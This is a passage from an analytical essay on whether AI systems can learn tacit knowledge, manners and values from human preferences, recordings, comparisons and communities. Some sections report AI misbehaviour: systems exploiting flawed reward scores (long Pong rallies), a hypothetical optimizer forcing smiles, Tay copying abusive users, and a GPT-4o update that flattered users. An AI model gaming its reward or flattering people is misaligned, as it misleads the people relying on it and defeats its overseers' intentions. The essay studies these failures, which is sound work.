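- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs with a common meaning go through a common mechanism. One component helps to produce "Paris" for every sentence that asks where the Eiffel Tower is, however someone phrases it. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition.
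- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with a common meaning also share some physical property, such as a pattern of activity in the network, which sets off the common mechanism.

Davies thought that ordinary neural networks fail the condition about syntactic structure. Such a network represents a word by a pattern of activity that varies with context, so "coffee" gets a slightly different pattern in "a cup of coffee" than in "drinking coffee". If the two phrases share no exact pattern, they won't necessarily set off the same mechanism.

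Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models give words with similar meanings similar patterns, and she thinks this is enough for the models to process them similarly. Her change seems reasonable, because Davies wanted the shared property only to ensure a shared mechanism. If experiments find the mechanism anyway, it matters less what triggers it.

Her evidence comes from experiments on a language model called GPT-J. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where the model stored particular facts and edited the numbers there. After one such edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In general, their edits changed the model's answers to reworded versions of a question and mostly didn't affect unrelated facts. If the model had memorised every sentence separately, changing one should not have changed the others.

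However, some edits didn't carry over to other wordings, and some changed facts they shouldn't have. Another group later found that editing the model in different places worked about as well, so the original method may not have found where the facts were stored. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and notes that GPT-J is an early model.

Even if Davies is right, what she calls tacit knowledge differs from what Polanyi meant. Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, so that knowledge is tacit only in the model, where nobody can read it from the numbers. Her argument makes it more plausible that a network could hold knowledge no one has stated, but it doesn't show that any network holds the knowledge friendliness requires. A more relevant experiment would look for whatever a model uses to judge rudeness, alter it, and check whether the model's verdicts on rudeness changed across many social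 situations while its other verdicts stayed the same.

### Scoring by comparison

People often find it easier to compare two things than to give either of them a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train simulated robots and players of video games. Their method has four steps, which run at the same time:

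1. The system tries the task, badly at first.
2. A person watches two clips of its attempts, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. She can also call them equal or say that she can't compare them.
3. A reward model learns to score the clips so that the scores predict her choices.
4. The system practises to earn higher scores from the reward model, which produces new attempts to compare.

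To turn scores into predictions, they used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If clip A has the score $r_A$ and clip B has the score $r_B$, the probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters:

| A's lead over B | Predicted chance that the person prefers A |
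|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 1 point | 73% |
| 2 points | 88% |
| 3 points | 95% |

Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

The reward model learns from errors in its predictions of a person's choices. Suppose it scores A one point above B, and so gives A a probability of 0.73 of being chosen. If the person chooses A, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If she chooses B, the penalty is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the training algorithm makes a larger correction to the scores. She never has to give a reason. To make better use of people's time, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and mostly asked people about pairs for which the models' predictions differed.

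In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how anyone could design a reward by hand for behaviour like this.

The backflip is a weaker example of teaching a machine something nobody could specify than people sometimes claim. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-written reward for backflips as a baseline for its own method. The researchers also made the comparisons themselves and then judged the result. People know what a backflip is and can see in about two seconds whether the robot has done one.

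Their tests on tasks with a known reward were more rigorous. The researchers hid the reward from the system, trained it on comparisons, and measured how much of the real reward it earned. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the real reward. Results on Atari games were mixed. In Qbert, the system that learned from human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

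Reward models for chatbots learn in much the same way, from people's choices between written answers, and the articulability gap suggests that they can pick up standards missing from written criteria. But this only works if people can recognise the better answer when they see it. A reader can tell at once which of two jokes is funnier, but she may not know for years whether advice about leaving her job was good.

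### Learning from the best support staff

Comparisons take extra work, but companies can also learn from what their staff already do. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied an AI assistant for people who provide technical support by online chat. It followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the worker could use or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations and steered it towards the kind of reply successful workers gave.

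The study covered 5,172 support workers. About 1,300 received the assistant, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare how workers' results changed when they got it with the results of colleagues who didn't have it yet. This method gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because a company may have reasons for starting with certain teams. But it does account for anything that affects everyone at once, such as a faulty software update that makes every customer's problem harder.

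With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and did better work, while the best and most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 working paper put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%.

We would expect this if the assistant were passing on the best workers' methods to everyone else, since the best workers already had them. Two other findings support this explanation. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) summarises an analysis of the conversations, which suggested that less skilled workers began to communicate more like highly skilled ones. The gains were also largest for moderately rare problems. A worker might seldom have seen such a problem, but her colleagues together had seen it often enough for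 the assistant to learn from them.

None of this proves that the assistant spread tacit knowledge. The 2023 paper calls its evidence "suggestive", and *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a report on a field experiment at Alibaba, describes the 2025 evidence only as "consistent with" the spread of good practice. Some of the benefit may have come from ordinary pretraining. For example, the assistant improved the workers' English, especially among those outside the United States, and a language model can learn English without the conversations of the company's best workers. It would help to compare the assistant with one that wasn't trained on those conversations.

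It is also unclear how much of what the assistant passed on was tacit. An experienced worker may know that a certain error message usually means an expired password, but never have had a reason to tell anyone. Collins would call that knowledge relational, and a good interviewer might have quickly learned it from her. Still, the company didn't need to know which of her habits she could explain, because the assistant could learn from all of them.

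Faster service isn't always better. At Alibaba, workers with AI help replied more quickly and wrote a larger share of the messages, while customers wrote less. The customers may have got their answers sooner, but they may also have had less chance to mention what was really bothering them.

### Recording people at work

Support workers already type everything they do into a chat window. For other office jobs, a company would have to record more, such as the screen and what the employee clicks and types. An AI agent learning to use a computer could study these recordings the way an apprentice watches over someone's shoulder. The recordings would include steps that the employee would not think to mention in an interview, like checking the date on an invoice before opening it.

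A recording of someone checking the dates on invoices wouldn't show why she did it. She might be checking because a colleague told her at lunch that a supplier had started sending old invoices twice. An agent that copied her might go on checking every supplier's dates for years, or it might treat the check as pointless and skip it. It could avoid both mistakes by asking her why she checks the dates.

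People may not know what makes their method work, as with the laser builders' short leads, and a recording may not show it either. Nintil describes Fogbank, a material for nuclear weapons that American engineers spent years learning to make again, even though they had the original instructions. The process had depended on an impurity that nobody on the first team knew about, and a film of that team at work would probably not have shown it.

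Consent is a problem even when the recording captures everything that matters. An employee may agree to be recorded because she is afraid to refuse her employer. Her screen also shows messages from customers and colleagues who never agreed to be recorded, and perhaps an email from her doctor. A company can delete names and passwords, but the details that explain her decisions are often confidential too. If she gives a customer more time to pay because his wife is ill, removing the illness from the record makes her decision look arbitrary.

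The best workers have a further reason to object, because their employer has less reason to pay them more if an AI assistant makes beginners nearly as good as they are. In the customer-support study, they gained least from the assistant, although their conversations were the most useful for training it. Some people may therefore prefer not to have their knowledge recorded, and an AI that is supposed to benefit them can't treat that preference as just an obstacle to collecting data.

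### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

Even if a machine could record everything a person did, with her full consent, it would still have to infer what she wanted. People don't always do what is best by their own standards, so the machine would also have to infer how good she is at getting what she wants, which it can't observe directly either.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both what she values and how she acts on those values. They describe a person using a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The reward function gives the value to her of each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

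Suppose the translator's laptop asks whether to keep or delete the scans of her father's letters, and she clicks "Keep". At least three pairs fit what she did:

| What she wants | Value of keeping | Value of deleting | How she chooses | What an AI should do for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To have the letters | +1 | −1 | Picks the highest value | Keep them |
| To be rid of the letters | −1 | +1 | Picks the lowest value | Delete them |
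| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | Always clicks "Keep" | Either |

A person who always picks the option she values least is *anti-rational*. The translator's click is consistent with her being anti-rational, though no one would believe that she is. Watching her for longer wouldn't rule this out. If she kept her wedding photographs and deleted her spam, an anti-rational woman who hated the photographs and loved the spam would have done the same.

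The same trick works for any behaviour. For a planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Reversing both the person's goals and her way of pursuing them leaves her behaviour unchanged. In fact, every possible reward function fits every possible behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour regardless. The AI can't play safe, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half as large as the largest regret possible. (Regret is the difference between the best result available and the one the AI gets.)

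When several explanations fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. If complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, the anti-rational translator is hardly more complicated than the sensible one, though she may seem so. A programmer only has to change "pick the highest" to "pick the lowest" and reverse the signs of the rewards.

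Simplicity may even favour the wrong explanation. A realistic description of a person has to include how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for things, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A much simpler explanation is that a person wants to do whatever she does, which requires only a record of her behaviour. But this implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. If the translator lets an agent delete the letters because she wrongly thinks the backup drive works, it implies that she wanted to lose them. It also implies that a man who breathes out some 20,000 times a day has a strong desire to produce carbon dioxide.

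Armstrong and Mindermann prove the part of the argument about reversed goals, assuming the programs are in a reasonable computer language. They only conjecture that a sensible description of a person is more complicated than these absurd ones, citing how much detail human biases involve, how often people disagree about what is rational, and how long philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple theory of rationality.

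### Where assumptions about error come from

People routinely judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. By the same theorem, they can't have learned to do this from watching behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a machine given a few of these assumptions could infer the rest from enough data.

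Preference learning already relies on assumptions that come from the researchers rather than from the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people usually choose what they value more, and that their mistakes are random and most common when the options are close in value. This rules out the anti-rational translator from the start. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so their reward model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence, however large the difference in scores.

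Reward models trained on human comparisons work well if people's errors are random, because the errors mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but they fail if people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose that readers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 73% of the time. The reward model will score the confident answer one point higher, and another 10,000 comparisons will only make the estimate of that gap more precise. Nothing in the comparisons shows whether the readers like confidence or are misled by it.

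Better assumptions have to come from elsewhere. People can state some of them, as when a man asks his friends not to let him text his ex-wife after midnight. Psychologists can find others through experiments in which they know the right answer. Language models may have learned many more in pretraining, because people often explain one another's mistakes in novels, advice columns and court judgments.

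The theorem also applies to writing, because writing is behaviour. A woman who writes that she regrets selling her house could be delighted, if she is anti-rational. But a model that learns to predict text also learns how people usually interpret such a sentence, and its developers can have it interpret people the same way. The theorem therefore rules out learning what people want from behaviour without any assumptions. It doesn't show that a machine can't acquire the assumptions people use, so it gives premise 4 only limited support.

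### New cases

A machine may also learn the right lesson from every example and still apply it in a way that would horrify its teachers. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that machines first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that developers then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected in *Magical Categories* (2008) that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would be better than any human at recognising expressions, so a smiley face would not fool it.

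Yudkowsky answered with a story he had heard in several versions and thought might not be true. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then tested it on 100 photographs they had held back. It got every one right. But in the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

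A teacher's labels can fit more than one way of sorting pictures. Suppose pictures differ only in three yes-or-no features, such as whether they contain a mouth, whether it curves upwards and whether it belongs to a living person. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible pictures, and $2^8 = 256$ ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels six of the pictures, four ways of sorting still fit all her labels, because each of the other two pictures could go either way. Real images can vary in far more ways, and any set of labels covers only a minute fraction of the possible images.

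Which of the remaining categories a machine learns depends on how it learns, and the labels can't guarantee that it will be the one the teacher meant. The teacher may not know exactly what she meant. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long dispute over whether to withdraw life support. Labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught a machine how to decide Schiavo's case, because nobody labelling them would have needed to think about life support.

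He wrote this before modern neural networks, which are quite good at extending categories as people do. A current language model would presumably not classify a molecular smiley face as a happy person. But the danger is greater when a system is optimized for a high score, since optimization may lead it to exactly the cases where the score is wrong. Christiano and colleagues saw a harmless example in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

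This remedy works if people see the strange behaviour before it does harm. People can easily watch a game of Pong and correct the player, but correcting a powerful system after its first large-scale mistake would be much harder. The system may not recognise beforehand that a case is new enough to ask about, which was also part of Zhu's worry in the 2018 exchange.

### What people do and what they value

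A machine built to make people smile would have the wrong goal even if it recognised smiles exactly as people do. As Yudkowsky points out, it could pull off people's faces and wire them into permanent smiles. A smile is usually a sign of something people value, and so is a click or a choice between two answers.

Researchers often don't make this distinction. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. These figures probably overstate how common the problem is, because the sample came from papers that cited at least one of four influential works, including the one with the backflip, and those four are largely about learning from human preferences. Papers that approach values in another way were less likely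 to be included. It may be more telling that 91% didn't refer to any specific group of people whose values the AI should follow.

The difference matters most when people behave badly. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter. Tay learned quite accurately from what its users did. They sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. The paper adds that most people cheat a little, and that someone could build a machine that is always honest or one that is only as honest as the average person. Most people would want the machine that is always honest, even if they behave more like the other one themselves.

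They recommend *anchoring* a machine's behaviour to values such as honesty and fairness, and using observation mainly to learn facts about the world. This brings back the difficulties of rules, since they accept that an honest machine should still be able to lie to a madman with a gun who asks where someone's wife is. But observation alone also has gaps. One of their examples is a robot wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They warn that if it had learned on a crowded New York street, it might have become a "demon wheelchair" that jostled everyone out of its way. Its designers had to decide which pedestrians it should copy, because it could not have learned that by watching more of them.

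## Knowledge held in bodies and communities

The robot wheelchair learned to use a pavement by watching pedestrians, whereas a child learns by walking on one and getting an immediate reaction after stepping on someone's foot. Some philosophers and sociologists hold that certain knowledge comes only from taking part like this, so no interview or recording could replace it. Dreyfus thought taking part required a body, while Collins thinks it requires membership of a community, which is harder to test.

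### Dreyfus and the chair

Dreyfus began writing when AI researchers mostly gave computers facts and rules. In a 1967 paper and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that this could never produce human intelligence, because something has to pick out which facts matter. A rule for picking them out would lead to the same regress as the maxims of Ryle's chess player. People avoid the regress because they are already in a situation. They have bodies that get hungry and tired, and they are usually in the middle of doing something, so only a few things around them stand out. For a computer with no needs, no fact is more relevant than any other until a programmer makes it so.

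One of Dreyfus's examples was recognising a chair. People can sit on kitchen chairs, deckchairs and dentists' chairs, but these share no shape that a programmer could specify. Being able to sit on something matters only to creatures whose knees bend the right way and who sometimes want to rest their legs. Dreyfus concluded that a machine would have to move around and use things as humans do before it could understand them as humans do.

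Dreyfus was wrong about driving as well as chess. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) recounts his claim that computers would never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can turn into explicit instructions. Collins thought they would never drive through traffic to a destination, because he saw this as social knowledge. Robotaxis now do it every day, though the companies limit where they go and keep people on call to help.

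Lowney doesn't think either man was simply wrong. Neural networks can learn to drive without anyone reducing driving to rules, which is a fair defence of what Dreyfus said about skill. But he expected the lack of rules to stop computers, and it didn't. A car can't use hunger or tiredness to pick out the relevant facts, so its designers help by deciding in advance that it should reach its destination and not hit anyone. An assistant gets no such short list of what matters, and the models that recommended walking to the car wash failed in much the way Dreyfus would have predicted.

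### Robots that learn from people's movements

Many recent robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images and an instruction in words and output movements. Developers train them largely by *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot's arms remotely while a computer records the session. They also use first-person video of people doing chores. People can therefore pass on a skill such as folding a towel without explaining it in words. According to *HuGe* (2026), such models have enabled robots to fold clothes and towels, insert connectors, assemble small parts, set a table and make coffee.

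The harder test is a task the robot hasn't practised. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence that combines skills from its training in new ways. It succeeded 80% of the time at folding T-shirts with a two-armed industrial robot, although the company had collected no recordings of that robot folding anything. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company says that experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempt with the same robot.

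The model had more trouble loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, failing on its own but succeeding when a person talked it through each step. Its developers found only two episodes in their training data in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some recordings from a public dataset. But The Decoder reported that the public recordings showed a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. The developers concede that with so much training data they can hardly tell which tasks are new to the model.

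Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, has reported the strongest sign that recordings of human activity help robots learn. In September 2026 it sent robots running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 homes they had never been in, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots had already practised these chores elsewhere. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that no independent reviewers have checked the company's results.

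*VLAct*, a model described in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), scored 82.5% on multi-step tasks with unfamiliar objects, against 47.5% for a comparison model. These scores aren't comparable with Figure's 56%, because the robot attempted each task only ten times and received partial credit for partly completed tasks.

Video of people doesn't always help robots learn. *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (2026) reports recording 100 first-person videos of people doing each of five tasks that its model had never practised. The model still could not do the tasks after the videos were added to its training. The videos showed human hands and real objects, whereas the test used a simulated robot, so the model may have failed to connect the two. Figure's *Project Go-Big*, however, claims that the company's robots learned to find their way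 around cluttered rooms from human video alone. Walking round a table may be easier to learn from video than picking up a glass, because a video shows where a person went but not how hard they gripped.

Dreyfus could reply that a robot has a body and moves around, which is what he asked for. But its body is quite unlike a human one, and it learns much of its skill from people's movements rather than its own experience. The robot still leaves nearly half the chores unfinished, but the gain from 9% to 56% makes it hard to argue that somatic knowledge, the kind held in a trained body, can't pass from people to machines. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company built an app to collect the recordings directly from people after outside suppliers couldn't provide enough data of the right quality.

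### The skill, or knowing what it is like

Whether a friendly AI needs bodily skill depends on its job. A robot that helps an old man out of the bath needs it. An agent that books his hotel doesn't, but it does need to know that a cheap room on the fourth floor is a poor choice for a man with bad knees if he has to climb stairs to it.

Dreyfus's argument implies that a machine without a body couldn't understand even this. Lenat, the founder of Cyc, answered him with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that she still had a body with a front and a back, and could build on that. Collins was more impressed by how much she had learned with so little use of her body (Collins and Evans, 2015, *Expertise Revisited I*).

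Collins suggested that Dreyfus had confused a community with its members. A community of creatures whose knees didn't bend wouldn't have chairs, or talk about them as people do. But somebody who can't sit can learn about chairs from others who can. If people brought up a lion cub that could talk, Collins wrote, it would learn to recognise chairs "in spite of its funny legs".

Madeleine is only one case, and Collins and Evans admit that Sacks wrote about her for a different purpose. Better evidence comes from *imitation games*, in which a judge questions two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who pretends to. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins attributes this to blind people spending their lives among sighted people's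 conversation, while few sighted people spend much time listening to the blind.

Language models have been trained on more text about stairs, hangovers and childbirth than any one person could read. By Collins's reasoning, they could have a good idea of what bodily life is like for people, at least the parts people talk about. But people rarely mention some parts. A carer may know from a slight stiffening in an old man's arm that he wants her to stop, though neither of them may ever have mentioned it. A care robot would probably have to learn that signal from the man himself, using pressure sensors and making a few mistakes as it learned.

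### Why the order of learning might matter

Collins thinks language models lack an upbringing more than they lack a body. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, he argued that learning from the internet is not *socialisation*, which means learning a community's ways by taking part while its members correct one's mistakes. Before children can read, they learn from their families to tell the truth and roughly what is right and wrong, so they have something to judge liars and cranks by when they later come across them in print. Developers reverse this order by training a model on everyone's writing, including that of liars and cranks, and correcting it afterwards.

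Later learning also has an order. A physicist gets a general training in physics before joining a small group of specialists who trust one another. Collins and Thorne contrast this with the haphazard way that models gather data. They describe developers' corrections as made "by hand", and compare them with the work of Orwell's Ministry of Truth, because whoever controls a model can override what it learned.

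Collins and Thorne use vaccines as their example. In spring 2025 they asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model said there was no link. They plan to keep asking, because the US health secretary had just announced a large research effort into the causes of autism. The answers might change if that effort produces many new papers, or if politicians put pressure on the models' developers. As with the fringe physics paper, Collins and Thorne doubt that a model could judge from publications alone which scientists the specialists take seriously.

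Collins is right that the order is different, but it may matter less than he thinks. By the time developers start correcting a model, it has learned to imitate both honest and dishonest writers, so the correction may only need to make it favour the honest ones. Families don't always teach the truth either, and a child from a bigoted home may owe her better opinions to something she read. But a family corrects whatever comes up, such as a four-year-old's lie about a biscuit, whereas developers mostly correct the kinds of behaviour they thought to look for.

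Researchers could test whether the order of training material matters by training two small models on the same material, giving one of them a trusted group's conversation first, and comparing how the two handle falsehoods. Collins and Thorne suggest that language models could allow many experiments on socialisation that would be unethical with people.

Collins also accepts that machines might acquire an equivalent of socialisation if they understood speech and recognised objects well enough. By 2026 he and Thorne thought that AI could already handle fluent speech or was about to. They could imagine a model being placed among gravitational-wave physicists and picking up understanding from their talk, as Collins himself had.

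### How a sociologist passed as a physicist

Collins first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with his fellow sociologists and went to almost every conference they held. He couldn't do their calculations, build their instruments or contribute to their papers, but he found that he could discuss the physics with them pretty well over lunch.

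Collins and Evans call this *interactional expertise*. Someone who has it has become fluent in the language of a practice, and able to make sound judgements about it, by talking with practitioners without doing what they do. Managers of technical projects often rely on it. Collins and Evans think ordinary life relies on it too, since men and women live together without having had all of each other's experiences. They conjecture that, in principle, no test using language alone could distinguish someone with this expertise from a full practitioner. They didn't really believe this when they began testing blind people, and were surprised to find no limit even there.

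An argument Collins had in 2000 gives some idea of what interactional expertise involves. He was talking to Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors with 4-kilometre arms. One of its scientists thought LIGO should first do more research on noise using its 40-metre prototype. Barish said the prototype was already quiet enough, and the longer arms would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed.

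Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", which the full-sized detectors would need to get enough light. It hadn't. He then asked whether a new configuration could bring new kinds of noise. Barish said "of course", but insisted that such noise would be a technical problem, not a fundamental one. Even so, Collins had found the weak point in an argument that had seemed decisive. He later challenged readers of the transcript to guess what he would ask next, to test whether they understood the subject as well as they felt they did.

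His first imitation game, which *Nature* reported in 2006, worked as follows:

1. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions.
2. Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email.
3. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers and tried to say which were Collins's.

Seven of the nine judges couldn't tell who was the physicist, and the other two chose Collins. The conditions of the test helped him, however. The rules banned mathematical questions, nobody asked personal ones such as who had supervised his PhD, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

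In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins tried a more elaborate version. He answered eight new questions, and so did three gravitational-wave physicists, three other physicists and astronomers from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer from one to four points without knowing who had written it, so the highest possible total was 32. These are the average totals from two of the groups of markers:

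| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists from outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

Only a few people took part, so a two-point difference means little. But the gap between Collins and the other physicists is fairly large, and he had no physics degree.

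The two outsiders, both social scientists, gave everybody roughly the same score, so they couldn't tell an expert from somebody who had picked up a little. An AI's users are often in the same position, which should worry anyone who judges an AI by how well it talks. In Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models*, one of the researchers behind a 2026 paper by Thorne, Collins and others warns of the risks "when fluent language is mistaken for expertise".

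### Could text do what conversation did?

Collins's success is a problem for his view of language models. If he learned to answer like a physicist through talk alone, a model that has read far more than he ever heard might learn to do so too. Madeleine's case supports the same conclusion, since much of what she knew came from books read to her.

The other physicists' low scores are only weak evidence that reading isn't enough. The best of them said he had relied on seminars, papers he had read as a reviewer, and popular articles. This is a small part of what exists, and a model can train on nearly all of it. His score therefore reflects how little he had read more than the limits of what text can teach.

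Another advantage of conversation is that people can correct each other. Collins could try out an objection on Barish and find out immediately whether it was a good one. Models get some correction too, from the people who rate their answers, but few of those people belong to the communities a model may have to deal with. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models to print and markets, which pass on what other people know. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the chatbot's answers. The chatbot gives access to a community's knowledge without belonging to the community, and for many purposes that access may be all the user needs.

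Access may not be enough for judging whom to take seriously. In 1996 Joe Weber published a paper claiming a link between bursts of gamma rays and the gravitational waves he thought he had detected. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. Physicists had stopped trusting Weber's results, but the paper looked respectable. In 2015, the screening software of a physics preprint server still passed it easily. That software was much cruder than a current language model, which would also have been trained on accounts of Weber's reputation, including Collins's.

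Collins and Thorne say that a model placed among the physicists would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They admit that Collins lacked it too. Since he scored 25 when the specialists scored 27, the apprenticeship can't be necessary for giving good technical answers, though it may matter more for recognising fringe science.

The obvious next step is to enter a current model in the same game. Collins has published the 2015 questions, so the new ones should cover something physicists have settled among themselves in the past month but not yet written up. Specialists would also have to mark the answers.

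### Norms that keep changing

The 2015 game also showed how quickly such knowledge goes out of date. One question was what noise a detector avoids by being underground. Collins had in mind the slight pull on the mirrors from changes in air density, which had been a good answer ten years earlier. Physicists had since found that this effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem. He was so sure of his answer that he thought the physicists had it wrong.

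A short conversation could have put that right, but Collins's knowledge of the people was harder to restore. In the first two days after the detectors picked up a gravitational wave in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 people, of whom he knew only roughly 20. He thought he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. One physicist joked that an odd argument was less odd considering who had made it. Collins didn't know the person who had made the argument, so he couldn't tell how seriously to take it.

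What counts as rude can change in the same way. Ringing a friend without warning used to be ordinary, and some people now expect a message first. A model trained on text from both periods might describe each custom accurately but be unable to identify which one a particular family follows this year. AI also raises new questions of manners. People haven't agreed on whether it is insulting to send a condolence letter that an AI wrote, so nobody could pass on the answer to a machine today. To respect such norms, an AI has to keep in touch with the people working them out.

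Newer training data can help with norms that people write about. To learn unwritten norms, a model would have to learn from people while they use it. Collins and Thorne observed in 2026 that models might store refinements from their conversations with individuals but did not build new knowledge from spoken discourse.

One obstacle is that training a model on new material can damage what it already knows. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested its general knowledge. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, and by 11% when they changed only the small part of a memory layer that the new facts used most. This is encouraging for facts, but they didn't test whether a model could keep up with a change in manners.

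Some companies already train models on what users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that many times a day it was updating the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, based on whether people accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. The model had learned something about when not to make a suggestion, which would be hard to teach with a rule.

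Users can also teach a model bad habits. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said that this had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Someone who gives an answer a thumbs-up may just have enjoyed reading it, whereas a parent who corrects a child usually cares how the child will turn out.

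Coaching is closer to an apprenticeship. The Decoder reports that after a person has talked π0.7 through a new chore, the developers can use the session to train the robot to do it alone. The person corrects the mistakes they see instead of rating the result. But this was one company's robot learning chores. Mistakes about a household's customs are harder to correct because they aren't always visible. For example, a guest who finds the robot rude may say nothing and not come back.

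### When people adapt to the machine

A machine that doesn't learn people's ways can still fit in if people change theirs. Collins has worried about this for years. In *Artifictional Intelligence: Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers* (2018), he warned that people might give way to machines that didn't understand them, long before any machine became cleverer than they were.

Some of this adapting is harmless. The translator might start keeping a folder labelled "safe to delete" for her agent. It would be sadder if she stopped joking in emails to her colleagues because their agents' summaries always took the jokes literally. On a larger scale, Farrell and colleagues raise the possibility that heavy use of models might make culture more uniform, because models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare. They also think developers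 could design models to bring out the variety in that data, and they don't claim to know which will happen.

People may also lose some of the skill they would need to correct a machine. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of experienced doctors who had routinely used AI for a few months to help find growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found fewer than they had before they started using it. In another study, programmers who used AI while learning a new software library understood it less well than those who learned without AI. Neither study is about manners or morals, but Chuma and colleagues want to leave judgements of value to the human community, which works only if the community stays good at making them.

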